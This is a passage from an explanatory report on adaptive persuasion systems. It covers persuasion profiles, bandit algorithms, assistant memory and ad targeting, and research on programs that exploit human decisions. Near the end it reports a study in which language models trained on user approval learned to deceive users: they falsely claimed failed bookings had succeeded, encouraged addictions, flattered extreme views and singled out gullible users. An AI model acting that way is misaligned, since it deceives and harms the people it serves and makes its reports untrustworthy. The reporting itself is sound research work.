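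An AI assistant can meet these conditions more easily than a hallway screen because users log in, a language model can rephrase any request, and many users say in the chat what they decided. *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (2011) examined whether people respond differently when they know about the profile.

### From responses to a profile

After a system sends a person one message that uses social proof, the person's observed response rate to social proof is either 0% or 100%, and neither is believable. The system therefore starts with a prior, an estimate it makes before it has any data on the person, and adjusts it after each message.

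Kaptein and van Halteren represent this estimate with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each response rate between 0 and 1 is. Its two parameters, a and b, work like successes and failures counted in advance. If the person responds to k of the next n messages, then

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

mean = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

A system might start with a Beta(2, 8) prior for the person's response rate to each strategy, which has a mean of 0.20. It then sends the person ten messages that use social proof and ten that use scarcity. If the person responds to four of the social-proof messages, the distribution for that strategy becomes Beta(6, 14), with a mean of 0.30. If they respond to one of the scarcity messages, the distribution for scarcity becomes Beta(3, 17), with a mean of 0.15. Both means fall between the prior mean of 0.20 and the observed rates of 0.40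 and 0.10, because ten messages are too few to rely on alone.

Social proof's three extra responses may have been luck. If scarcity actually works better, a system that sends only social proof will never collect the data to show it. This is a bandit problem, which Kaptein and van Halteren addressed with Thompson sampling. Before each message, the system draws one random value from each strategy's Beta distribution and uses the strategy with the highest value. In the example, it chooses social proof about 88% of the time and scarcity about 12%, so it keeps testing scarcity while mostly using the strategy that has worked better.

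As evidence accumulates, the curves narrow and the system experiments less often. If each type's observed rate were unchanged after 100 messages, scarcity would almost never produce the highest draw.

The prior can come from other users. Beta(2, 8) describes a population whose response rates average 20% and typically differ from that by about 12 percentage points. Combining one person's data with everyone else's to make an estimate is called partial pooling. This prior counts as much as ten messages, so the person's own record has a weight of one sixth after two messages, one half after ten and ten elevenths after a hundred. If response rates varied less from person to person, the prior would deserve more weight, because other people's responses would better predict this person's.

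### The email trial

Kaptein and van Halteren tested the algorithm on 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service. Users carried a small motion sensor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. The service emailed them a reminder after three days without an upload, and another after six. The researchers wrote extra sentences for these emails that appealed to authority ("Experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads"), social proof or scarcity. The system used a small image in the email to detect when a user opened it, and counted an upload within the next 24 hours as a success.

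The trial ran for six months in 2011 and compared four randomly formed groups. One received the standard reminder with no added strategy. Another always received an appeal to authority, which 80 people in a pretest had rated the most motivating. A third received a random mix of all the messages, including the standard one. The algorithm chose the messages for the fourth group.

| Group | Successful reminders | Users who dropped out | Chance of success after ten more reminders, starting from 25% |
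|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reminder | 28.5% | 25.1% | 16% |
| Authority only | 24.2% | 26.0% | 16% |
| Random mix | 25.6% | 20.8% | 19% |
| Chosen by the algorithm | 26.3% | 18.9% | 22% |

The standard reminder had the highest raw success rate, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. The algorithm did better only in a statistical model of how quickly reminders lose their effect. The last column of the table is calculated from that model's coefficients. Reminders lost their effect significantly more slowly with the algorithm than with the standard reminder (p = 0.017) or authority alone (p = 0.006), but not significantly more slowly than with the random mix (p = 0.13). The model also gave all four groups the same starting point, so any difference between them could appear only as a difference in the rate of decline.

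Dropout was lowest in the algorithm's group, but the four groups' rates did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.15). The trial's best evidence for persuasion profiles is indirect. No strategy was better than the others on average, yet the model fitted the data significantly better when it allowed each strategy's effect to vary from person to person. People apparently differed in what they responded to, but the trial could not show that learning those differences worked better than just varying the messages.

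### Snacks and online shops

*Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012) tested profiles from a questionnaire instead. Its 73 participants tried to snack less for two weeks with the help of text messages. One group received messages using the persuasive strategy they were most susceptible to, according to their answers. A second group received messages using the strategy they were least susceptible to, and a third received a random mix. The study reported that snacking fell most in the group whose messages matched their profiles.

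Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014), in *Persuasive Messages*, reanalysed the same experiment and came to a different conclusion. They kept only the 55 people who had filled in their food diary at least twice each week, and used a model that allowed for differences in how much people usually snack. In the first week nobody received messages, and in the second everyone received one a day.

| Messages | People | Unhealthy snacks per day, week 1 | Week 2 |
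|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting strategy | 21 | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| Worst-fitting strategy | 16 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| Random mix | 18 | 1.14 | 0.47 |

The best-fitting strategy cut snacking by about half a snack a day more than the worst-fitting one, a significant difference. Each group saw a single strategy every day, so variety cannot explain the gap, and the questionnaire must have captured something useful. But the random mix did at least as well as the best-fitting strategy. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people tire of even a good strategy when they see it daily.

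They also conclude that the random mix and the best fit are equally effective, but a sample of 39 people is too small to show that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.68 snacks a day in favour of the random mix to 0.22 in favour of the best fit, so profiling could still have a modest benefit. The random mix does have one advantage for designers, which is that nobody needs to fill in a questionnaire.

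Results from shops are more favourable to profiles. Kaptein (2011), in *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, reported that an online shop earned more revenue when it learned profiles from its customers' behaviour than when it did not adapt. Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen (2018), in *Automated adaptive selling*, ran three field studies with online retailers and found that customers clicked significantly more often when the messages adapted to them. These studies took place in working shops, where customers spent their own money. Judging by the email and snack studies, however, a random mix of strategies is the hardest alternative for a profile to beat, so better results than a shop that never varies its message could be due to variety rather than the profile.

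### How many messages does it take?

Users in the email trial received about nine reminders each, an average of just over two for each of the three strategies and the standard message. That gives a system very little to learn from.

The priors in that trial were also weak. Based on the pretest, the algorithm began with an estimated success rate of 52% for authority, but gave that estimate the weight of only about one and a half messages. Two ignored emails were enough to lower it to 22%, and one success would have raised it to 71%. A weak prior made sense because the pretest had measured opinions rather than uploads. The 52% estimate was in fact about twice the real rate. But the weak prior also meant that one or two chance events could greatly change a person's profile.

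A standard calculation shows how much data a reliable profile would need. Suppose a person responds to 20% of messages that use scarcity and 25% of those that use social proof. To detect this difference with a 5% significance level and 80% power (that is, an 80% chance of finding a difference that really exists), a system needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

messages for each strategy. At one message a day, this would take six years, and the person's tastes might change in the meantime.

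Large differences take far fewer messages to detect. If the true response rates were 10% and 40%, about 29 messages per strategy would be enough. A system can also benefit before it is sure which strategy is better, because Thompson sampling shifts towards the better one as evidence grows. Wrongly choosing a strategy with a 20% response rate over one with a 25% rate loses only one response in every 20 messages. Still, differences of a few percentage points are almost impossible to detect in one person's data.

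A company with a million users can send 1,090 messages of each type in minutes. It can quickly learn which messages work on average, or on a group such as students who shop at night, and apply that to a new student. A new user's "personal" profile is therefore based largely on other people's responses. The user's own behaviour changes the profile much only after many messages, or if the user is very different from everyone else.

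### When to send a message

A system can learn when to send messages by trying different moments, just as it tries different strategies. Timing matters because someone in a meeting can't act on a reminder to go for a walk. HeartSteps, a research app that encourages people to walk, tests timing with a micro-randomised trial. Several times a day, the app decides at random whether to send a suggestion, and the researchers compare how many steps people take in the next half hour with and without one.

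The system must sometimes send nothing, so that it can compare what a user does with and without a message. Suppose a user walks 300 steps after a lunchtime suggestion and 250 at lunchtime without one, but 400 in the early evening either way. An app that counted only the steps after its messages would send its suggestions in the evening, when the user walks home from work anyway. Comparing those counts with the steps taken when no message was sent shows that the suggestion makes a difference only at lunchtime.

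Every group in the email trial received reminders, so a user who had already planned to upload that day counted as a success for whichever strategy the email contained. The trial could therefore compare different reminders, but it could not measure whether a reminder made a user more likely to upload than no reminder.

Learning about timing also requires more data. Three strategies at four times of day make twelve combinations, and the system must estimate each one separately unless it assumes that, say, an appeal to authority works equally well in the morning and at night.

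Messages may also weaken the ones that follow. In the email trial, reminders became less effective the longer people had used the service and the more reminders they had received. Some of this decline may have happened because people were losing interest in the service itself. But if reminders do weaken later ones, a system that chooses whatever is most likely to work now may send too many. To avoid this, it would have to weigh today's response against a weaker one next week. The fitness service instead stopped after two unsuccessful reminders and sent no more until the user uploaded again.

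### What a conversation adds

A reminder email uses one strategy and gets one response. In a conversation, a persuader may cite an expert, tell a sad story and ask about the other person's children before that person agrees, so it is hard to tell which of these persuaded them.

For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 online conversations in which one human participant tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. Before the chat, participants answered questions about their personality, their values and how they make decisions. Wang and colleagues labelled the sentences in 300 of the conversations with ten persuasion strategies and analysed the decisions of 252 people.

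On average, explaining how to donate was the only strategy significantly linked with donating. Even that link may not reflect persuasion, since people who have already decided to give are more likely to ask how. Emotional appeals had no link with donations overall, but the link became more positive the more extraverted people were. Asking for a small donation first (foot-in-the-door) had a stronger link with donating among people who described themselves as intuitive decision-makers. This result is especially relevant to assistants because it connects a strategy with how someone decides rather than with who they are.

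But the persuaders chose their own words and adapted them to their partners, so these links do not prove that a strategy worked. With five personality traits and ten strategies, there were also 50 pairs to test, and two or three would appear significant by chance alone. At least six did, so some of the links may be real, but it is unclear which. Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into them.

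What people say in a chat can be a poor measure of success. Of the 236 people in their study who agreed to donate during the conversation, 88 gave nothing. An assistant that counted every "yes" as a success would learn which messages get people to say yes, even if they say it only to end the conversation politely.

### Tracking persuasion turn by turn

To learn during a conversation, a system needs to detect how the other person is reacting. One method that takes little compute is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a property of a text from the numbers inside a language model as it processes the text. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes to estimate whether persuasion was succeeding, which strategy the persuader was using and what personality the other person had. They used a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and about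 100 training examples per category, all written by another model, GPT-4o.

The researchers tested the probes on the donation chats and on a set of conversations between AI systems. Most of the original conversations ended in successful persuasion, so they had GPT-4.1 write additional failures. In the donation chats, which averaged 20 turns, the success probe was most accurate around turns 8 to 12, when people usually said whether they would give. In the AI conversations, it was most accurate in the last two turns, because the simulated listeners tended to stay sceptical until the end and then give in. A system trained only on simulated listeners might therefore learn to keep pressing long after a human has decided.

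In one donation chat, the probe's estimated probability of success fell sharply when the person wrote "I just can't see doing that". It rose again when the conversation closed with "Have a nice day!", which the probe apparently misclassified as agreement. The probe seems to detect decisions that people have already put into words, and detecting an unspoken change of belief is harder.

The personality probes worked better than direct questions to a language model for extraversion, but worse for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Jaipersaud and colleagues also found the link between extraversion and emotional appeals in both sets of conversations. This is weaker support than it appears, because one set was the donation chats where Wang and colleagues first found the link, and the other had no human participants.

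### Can language models use a person's cues?

A language model can build an argument around a person's remark without needing a fixed list of strategies. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models do this in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests. Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, simulated the clients they had to persuade, using a description of each client's personality, occupation and way of speaking that the persuader could not see. DeepSeek-v3.2 then scored the conversations on a 9-point scale.

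Some persuaders used the cues well. When a client mentioned being a lab technician, one persuader adapted its argument to a scientific way of thinking, and the client changed their mind. But another persuader suggested keeping a journal, which was reasonable in general but wrong for a client who wanted quick results. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, averaged 5.8 points for persuasion, and the weakest, Qwen3-8B, averaged 4.1.

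When Han and colleagues showed the persuaders a description of the client and told them to plan with it, persuasion scores rose by 18% on average. Only part of that gain came from knowing the client. In the debates, DeepSeek-v3.2 as persuader scored 4.81 without a description, 5.17 with one chosen to be as unlike the client as possible, and 5.87 with the right one. The wrong description therefore produced about a third of the gain that the right one did.

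Han and colleagues also trained a small model to guess the description from the conversation, which is closer to what an assistant would have to do. Its guesses raised the persuasion scores of two models by an average of 9%. The guesses were not very accurate. In the debates, they scored about 52% for similarity to the true description, compared with 47% for the deliberately wrong descriptions. Han and colleagues suggest that a guess helps if the details relevant to the conversation are right, even when much of the rest is wrong.

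These gains came from persuading a language model playing a person, and real people may react differently. To check, Han and colleagues had five people debate one of the persuaders in 50 conversations, then repeated the debates with simulated versions of the same people. The average persuasion scores were similar, at 4.94 for the humans and 4.77 for the simulations, but the correlation between the paired scores was only about 0.45. The simulations therefore predicted the model's overall persuasiveness fairly well, but were much worse at predicting which conversations would succeed. The AI judge also scored the human participants, based only on the conversations.

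## What do today's assistants record about their users, and who uses it?

An assistant's guess about how someone decides disappears at the end of a chat unless the company stores it. The largest assistants now have a memory feature that stores information about a user and uses it in later conversations. A student who mentions in March that they fear long contracts may get advice in June that takes the fear into account. The company, the country and the settings determine whether it also affects the ads the student sees.

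### What ChatGPT wrote down about 80 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the memories ChatGPT had saved about its users. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of active use. The participants used their right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, to get a copy of their data from OpenAI, and donated it to the researchers.

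When ChatGPT saved a memory, it called an internal tool named "bio", which left a trace in these files. Dash and colleagues found 2,050 memories and matched each one with the user's message just before it. Of the 80 people, 65 had memories, with an average of about 32 each. In the conversations that produced memories, roughly one message in eleven led to one.

Users had asked for very few of these memories. The researchers searched the messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found a request behind only 84 memories, or 4%. By this measure, ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. The test is crude because it would miss requests such as "from now on, call me Sam". But even if it missed ten requests for each one it found, ChatGPT would still have created most of the memories unprompted.

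According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT could save useful details without being asked, but OpenAI had trained it not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. To check this, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label every memory using the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 28% of memories as containing personal data, most often names and details of a person's economic, social or cultural identity. It labeled 7% as containing special-category data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Health data was the most common kind and appeared in the saved memories of 35% of participants.

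These shares are approximate. When two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74%. The 28% figure also depends on a narrow reading of the law. The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, which, read literally, includes even a taste in music stored in someone's account.

### Desires, intentions and fears

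Dash and colleagues also looked for psychological content, using seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. GPT-4o found at least one category in 52% of the memories, and 97% of the people with memories had at least one such entry. These labels are more reliable than the ones for personal data. The researchers agreed with each other 96% of the time and with the model 93% of the time.

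The table gives an example of each category from the study. The last column suggests how an assistant or a seller could use each example. The researchers did not test these uses. The shares add up to more than 100% because a memory can belong to several categories.

| Category | Share of psychological memories | Example | Possible bearing on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | 73% | Strongly wants to make meaningful changes in his life | May welcome an offer that promises a fresh start |
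| Intentions | 16% | Wants to work on self-regulation | May accept a spending limit, or struggle to resist a temptation |
| Emotions | 14% | Sometimes feels lonely despite friends and family | May respond to warmth or company |
| Beliefs | 11% | Relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short | May follow a recommendation without checking it |
| Knowledge | 7% | Did not know what a Gantt chart, a kind of project timetable, was | May need an explanation before choosing |
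| Percepts (how a person experiences things) | 7% | Finds that marijuana helps them slow down and not rush tasks | May otherwise decide in haste |
| Understanding of non-literal language | 2% | Compares their hair to a basket of bananas | Probably none |

Another memory recorded that the user feared failure, especially in major career decisions. This is close to a decision pattern, because someone with that fear may hesitate over any job offer. An assistant could help the user plan for what happens if the new job goes wrong, while a company that sells career courses could present its course as the only safe choice.

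Such entries were a minority, however. Almost three quarters of the psychological memories were desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences, so most concerned what people want rather than how they choose. Users had also usually described these things themselves. For example, the person who rushes through tasks had told ChatGPT so, and it did not have to infer this from the timing of their messages.

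Dash and colleagues argue that ChatGPT favours lasting characteristics over passing states, since it records far more desires and intentions than emotions and percepts. They think this suits an assistant that works with the same person for months, whereas advertising platforms can make do with broad interest groups. But these categories don't reliably show how long something lasts, since a desire for pizza may be gone by the evening and a fear of failure can last for decades.

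### How accurate were the memories?

According to the study's abstract, 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. But that figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's past messages and earlier memories. The average falls to 47% when the comparison covers only the message that triggered the memory. Some of the overlap is coincidence, because a long chat history contains most common words. A memory can also reuse a person's words but get the meaning wrong.

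GPT-4o's ratings of whether each memory followed from the user's history are more informative. GPT-4o rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 examples, and their ratings matched GPT-4o's about 94% of the time. Some of the poorly rated memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access.

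Roughly one memory in five was therefore an inference. After a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. This is probably true, but the user may have been making a playlist for someone else. ChatGPT could similarly be wrong to infer impatience from the student's question about today's payment.

These figures come from 80 regular users of one assistant. Nearly all were from the United States and Europe, and 73% were men, so the figures may not hold for other users. People willing to donate their chats may also share less sensitive information in them than people who refuse.

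### Rewriting a question to reveal less

Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that warns users about what ChatGPT might remember from a message and suggests a more private wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The user seeks the same help without stating that they smoke.

The tool first has to predict what ChatGPT would save. The researchers taught three openly available language models to do this using examples from five users, either by training them further on about 87 messages or by putting ten examples in the prompt. Two of the researchers judged roughly four in five of the best model's predicted memories to be very close to the real ones. The team then used the models to estimate what ChatGPT would have stored if it had saved a memory from every message. The share of memories with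 personal data would have risen only from 28% to between 32% and 35%, but there would have been about eleven times as many memories.

The researchers compared 36 original messages with their rewritten versions. GPT-4o rated the rewritten version more private in 94% of cases for the trained model and in every case for the model with examples in its prompt. The researchers' own ratings were similar. The researchers also judged that ChatGPT's answers remained useful for 87% of the trained model's rewrites and 91% of the other model's.

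This test did not check whether ChatGPT would stop saving memories, and asking an impersonal question may not prevent it. When one user in the study asked what the philosopher Schopenhauer meant by a sentence, ChatGPT saved a note that the user was exploring Schopenhauer's ideas. A question about quitting cannabis could produce a similar note. Rewriting also removes details that a good answer may need, such as the age and symptoms of someone who asks about diabetes, and it cannot hide what the user chooses or how long they take to reply.

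### From single notes to a running summary

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's memory since introducing the kind that Dash and colleagues studied. Its June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes three stages. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved individual notes during a conversation, and many of them went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles memories from a user's past chats. The version launched in June 2026 relies mainly on this process.

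OpenAI says the original notes depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. Dash and colleagues found that such instructions prompted only 4% of the notes, so ChatGPT must have written many of them in response to weaker cues. The new system is designed to pick up even more of what users mention in passing. It also updates its memories, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a past trip once July is over. OpenAI cut the computing power needed to run the system for free users to about a fifth of what it was, and began offering it to them too.

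A decision pattern shows up only over several choices, so a system that compares many chats is better placed to detect one. OpenAI gives no example of ChatGPT remembering such a pattern. Its examples are a user's camera equipment, vegetarian diet, home town and preference for hotels with strong air conditioning, which describe who the user is or what they have and want.

The figures from the 80 donors may not hold for the new system, which can combine many chats into one memory. Researchers then have no single message to compare that memory with.

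### What users can see and delete

ChatGPT users can read a summary of what it remembers, correct it and switch memory off. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can use past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". ChatGPT can also show which chat, file or email it used for an answer, but this list may be incomplete too.

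Removing something from ChatGPT's memory can take several steps. Suppose the student mentioned a debt while asking about phones. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the debt less often but deletes nothing. To remove the information, the student has to delete the saved note, the original chat, and any file or connected email that mentions the debt. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days. Asking in a temporary chat would have been easier, because temporary chats create no memories.

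Google's Gemini has a similar summary that users can edit. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists what the company collects, including prompts, files, data from connected apps, logs of how people use the app, and "personalised insights" generated from their chats. By default, Google deletes this activity after 18 months. Human reviewers read some chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals. If a user turns activity saving off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours. Google keeps some data, such as how often a person uses Gemini, until they delete their Google account.

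Gemini can also draw on years of data from outside the chat. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) presents a feature that connects the assistant to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. The feature is off by default, and users choose which apps to connect. Google first offered it to paying subscribers in the United States and extended it to free users there within two months (The Keyword, 2026).

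Woodward, a Google vice-president, warns that the feature can misread people. Gemini might see hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course and conclude that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son, who plays it. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour face the same problem. If the man notices the mistake, he can correct it by telling Gemini that he doesn't like golf.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has an assistant called Meta AI. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) lists what Facebook's privacy policy allows the company to record: prompts, the AI's responses, the actions users request and their feedback. The policy also covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user. If a friend asks Meta AI how to help a student with a debt, Meta may learn of the debt even if the student has never used the assistant.

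### Which chats influence ads?

The three companies have different policies on using conversations for advertising.

| Assistant | Do chats influence ads? | What can users do? | Which topics are off limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Yes, in most regions since 16 December 2025 | Adjust their ad preferences, but not opt out | Health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and union membership |
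| ChatGPT, Free and Go plans | Yes, the current chat, plus past chats and memory if the user allows it | Turn personalisation off, or pay for a plan without ads | No ads near personal health, mental health or politics |
| Gemini app | No, as of 26 October 2026 | | |

Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats with its assistant about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots on its other platforms. The company treats the chat like any other sign of interest, such as a "like" on a hiking page. Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users cannot opt out of this use of their chats. They can limit it somewhat, because Meta combines WhatsApp chats with a person's other accounts only if the person has linked them in its Accounts Center.

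Instagram's revised privacy policy also no longer details what information Meta uses to choose ads, according to *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025).

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that past chats can influence ads only if the user has switched on both personalised ads and memory. The company did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. These conditions explain why reports disagree about whether past chats influence ads. With personalisation off, users still see ads based on the current chat. Users on the Free plan can remove all ads if they accept fewer messages and features.

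Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, so the phone company in the student's case would not learn about the debt. It wouldn't need to, because OpenAI's system matches ads to users. OpenAI has also promised safeguards against very narrow targeting, but the advertisers' version of its *Ads in ChatGPT* presents the product as a way to reach people as they "explore, compare, and decide".

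The lists of excluded topics do little to protect information about how users make decisions. They mostly cover who a person is and what they believe. Meta's list, for example, would keep a user's religion or illness out of its advertising, but it does not include impatience, a fear of missing out or a habit of giving in to deadlines. An advertiser selling a phone contract could find those traits more useful than a person's religion.

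Google tells users that it does not use their Gemini chats to show them ads and promises to inform them clearly if this changes, but it is preparing for such a change. Six weeks after Google last updated the page with this promise, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was hiring a director to develop ads for the Gemini app. The ad system would use the context of several messages to match users with ads. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) links the plan to slower growth in Google's advertising business.

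Google has tested ads in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in conversation. In October 2026 it changed its privacy policy so that insights from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive can influence those ads, according to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

Policies of this kind can change quickly. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* noted that OpenAI was not interested in putting ads in ChatGPT at the time, and advised readers to take this "with a pinch of salt". OpenAI began testing ads 15 months later. Microsoft had already put ads in its Copilot assistant and was planning a feature that would base them on the whole conversation instead of the latest message.

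### Mouse movements and abandoned carts

The best public evidence that companies use signs of hesitation comes from online shops. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set different prices for different customers. They had ordered several firms that help retailers set prices to hand over documents, and the findings draw on those from six: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey. The firms the staff examined had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops.

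The staff found that retailers can track how customers move the mouse and which products they leave in an online cart, and can use this to tailor prices. Either behavior could be a sign of hesitation. If the student leaves a €480 phone in the cart overnight, the shop might offer €20 off, assuming that a small discount will persuade an undecided customer. But the student may have been waiting for payday, and then the shop would lose €20 on a sale it was going to make anyway.

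The FTC's staff described these as initial findings from an ongoing study. To protect the firms' trade secrets, they published only hypothetical examples, such as a shop that identifies a customer as a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers first. The findings therefore show what the tools can do, but not how many shops use mouse movements in this way or how much prices change as a result.

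Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, said that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices, but an accompanying post by FTC staff called the practice "relatively nascent". The commissioners voted three to two to release the report, and the two who voted against it issued a dissent. The findings concern retailers and their suppliers, and do not show that any AI assistant does the same.

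### Does any assistant estimate how its users decide?

As of December 2026, no public document appears to show a deployed assistant estimating how far ahead a user plans, how much they hesitate or which kinds of message they respond to. OpenAI, Google and Meta mention none of these in their descriptions of memory and advertising. Dash and colleagues reported no such estimates either, but their categories were not designed to find them, so a note that someone puts off big decisions could have been classified as a belief or left unclassified.

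The companies do collect data that would help them estimate how people decide. Google logs people's interactions with Gemini. OpenAI already uses behaviour to predict at least one trait, whether a user is under 18, so that it can avoid showing ads to children. The signals it uses include the topics users discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how their use changes over time.

An advertising system could also learn a user's decision pattern without any file describing it. OpenAI selects ads for their "expected relevance and outcomes", and if personalisation is on, the system can use information about which ads a user has hidden or engaged with. If the outcome is a click, the system has to estimate how likely the user is to click on each ad. After showing the student enough ads, it might give higher estimates whenever an offer has a deadline. OpenAI does not explain how it predicts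 outcomes, so it is unclear whether the predictions depend on how an ad persuades or only on what it sells.

The student would probably not find such a pattern in ChatGPT's settings. Users can see the ads they have viewed and the topics that influenced those ads, but a prediction about deadlines would be a number inside the ad system. Evidence of it would probably have to come from OpenAI or from a regulator that can demand internal documents, as the FTC did with the pricing firms.

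## Can a system learn by itself to exploit the way people decide?

Researchers have tested on a small scale whether a system can learn to exploit people's decision patterns, as an ad system might by using deadlines. In a 2020 experiment, researchers deliberately trained a program to find weak points in human choice. In later experiments, they rewarded language models only for pleasing their users, and some learned to single out the users who were easiest to exploit.

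### A program trained to steer choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes two programs. One, a neural network, learned to predict people's next choice from their earlier choices and the results. The other, called the adversary, controlled part of the task, such as which choices earned a reward. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and coming to repeat those that scored well. It scored whenever the choices matched what the researchers had specified.

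Training the adversary takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many for human volunteers, so the researchers trained it against the neural network. They then tested it on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

| Task | People whose choices trained the network | People tested | What the adversary controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Which choices paid | People chose the target square 70% of the time |
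| Pressing a key for one shape but not another | 770 | 139 | When each shape appeared | 11.7 errors per person, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Ten-round trust game | 232 | 209 (maximum profit), 155 (fair split) | How much the trustee paid back | The profit version earned significantly more, and the fair version narrowed the gap between the players |

In the first task, people chose between a left and a right square and saw a smiley face if their choice earned a reward. The adversary tried to steer them toward one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither was better overall. It could, however, assign the other square's rewards to moments when the person was unlikely to choose it, so that few people saw them. With people who tended to switch back to the target after an unsuccessful try of the other square, it used up one of that square's rewards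 right after that try. The study compared the 70% of choices that went to the target with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest, rather than with a control group.

The effect on key presses was small, about two extra errors in 350 trials. In that task the adversary received no information about the person's responses. It could only move more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes.

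The trust game was the kind that Hula and colleagues used to estimate planning horizons. When its goal was maximum profit, the adversary learned on its own to repay investors generously at first, then cut repayments sharply and return nothing in the last round. The version that aimed for equal earnings shows that the same method can also serve a goal most people would accept.

In the games with squares and money, the adversary adapted to each person by using the network's running summary of their choices. This summary contained at most ten numbers and worked as a profile, though nobody had decided what it should describe or given the numbers labels such as "impatient" or "likes to alternate".

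The adversary depended on an accurate model of how people choose. An adversary trained on the simulated people steered them to the target 76% of the time, while one trained on a standard learning formula instead of human data did so only 58% of the time. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* had found something similar in simulations of the two-option task. A reward schedule optimised for the right model of the chooser produced the target choice 64% of the time. One optimised for the wrong model did so 53% of the time, slightly less than the 55% for a schedule based on general principles.

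The task later became a competition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* reports that the organisers paired each of 3,521 people with one of several algorithms. One of these, RaCaS, rewarded the target option in a regular pattern with growing gaps and suspended the pattern whenever the person chose the other option.

People in these tasks had little information besides the program's feedback, and each smiley face was worth one cent. Someone choosing a phone contract can compare prices elsewhere and has more reason to, because more money is at stake. But language models can influence a choice in many more ways than by deciding when a smiley face appears.

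### Language models trained to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a language model for user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. It replied to simulated users, and another language model rated the replies from the user's point of view. They counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the model on these, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

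The study used four environments. In the first, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drugs or overspending. In the second, users wanted to book a trip or a restaurant table, but the booking tool always failed and only the assistant could see the error. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something risky. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

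At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage habits users wanted to indulge, and the booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The model advising on risky choices left out the drawbacks, and the one answering political questions agreed even with extreme views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

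Some users of a therapy chatbot would probably not reward it for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided users into "gameable" ones, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and others who preferred sound advice. The chatbot received notes about each user, presented as its memory, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

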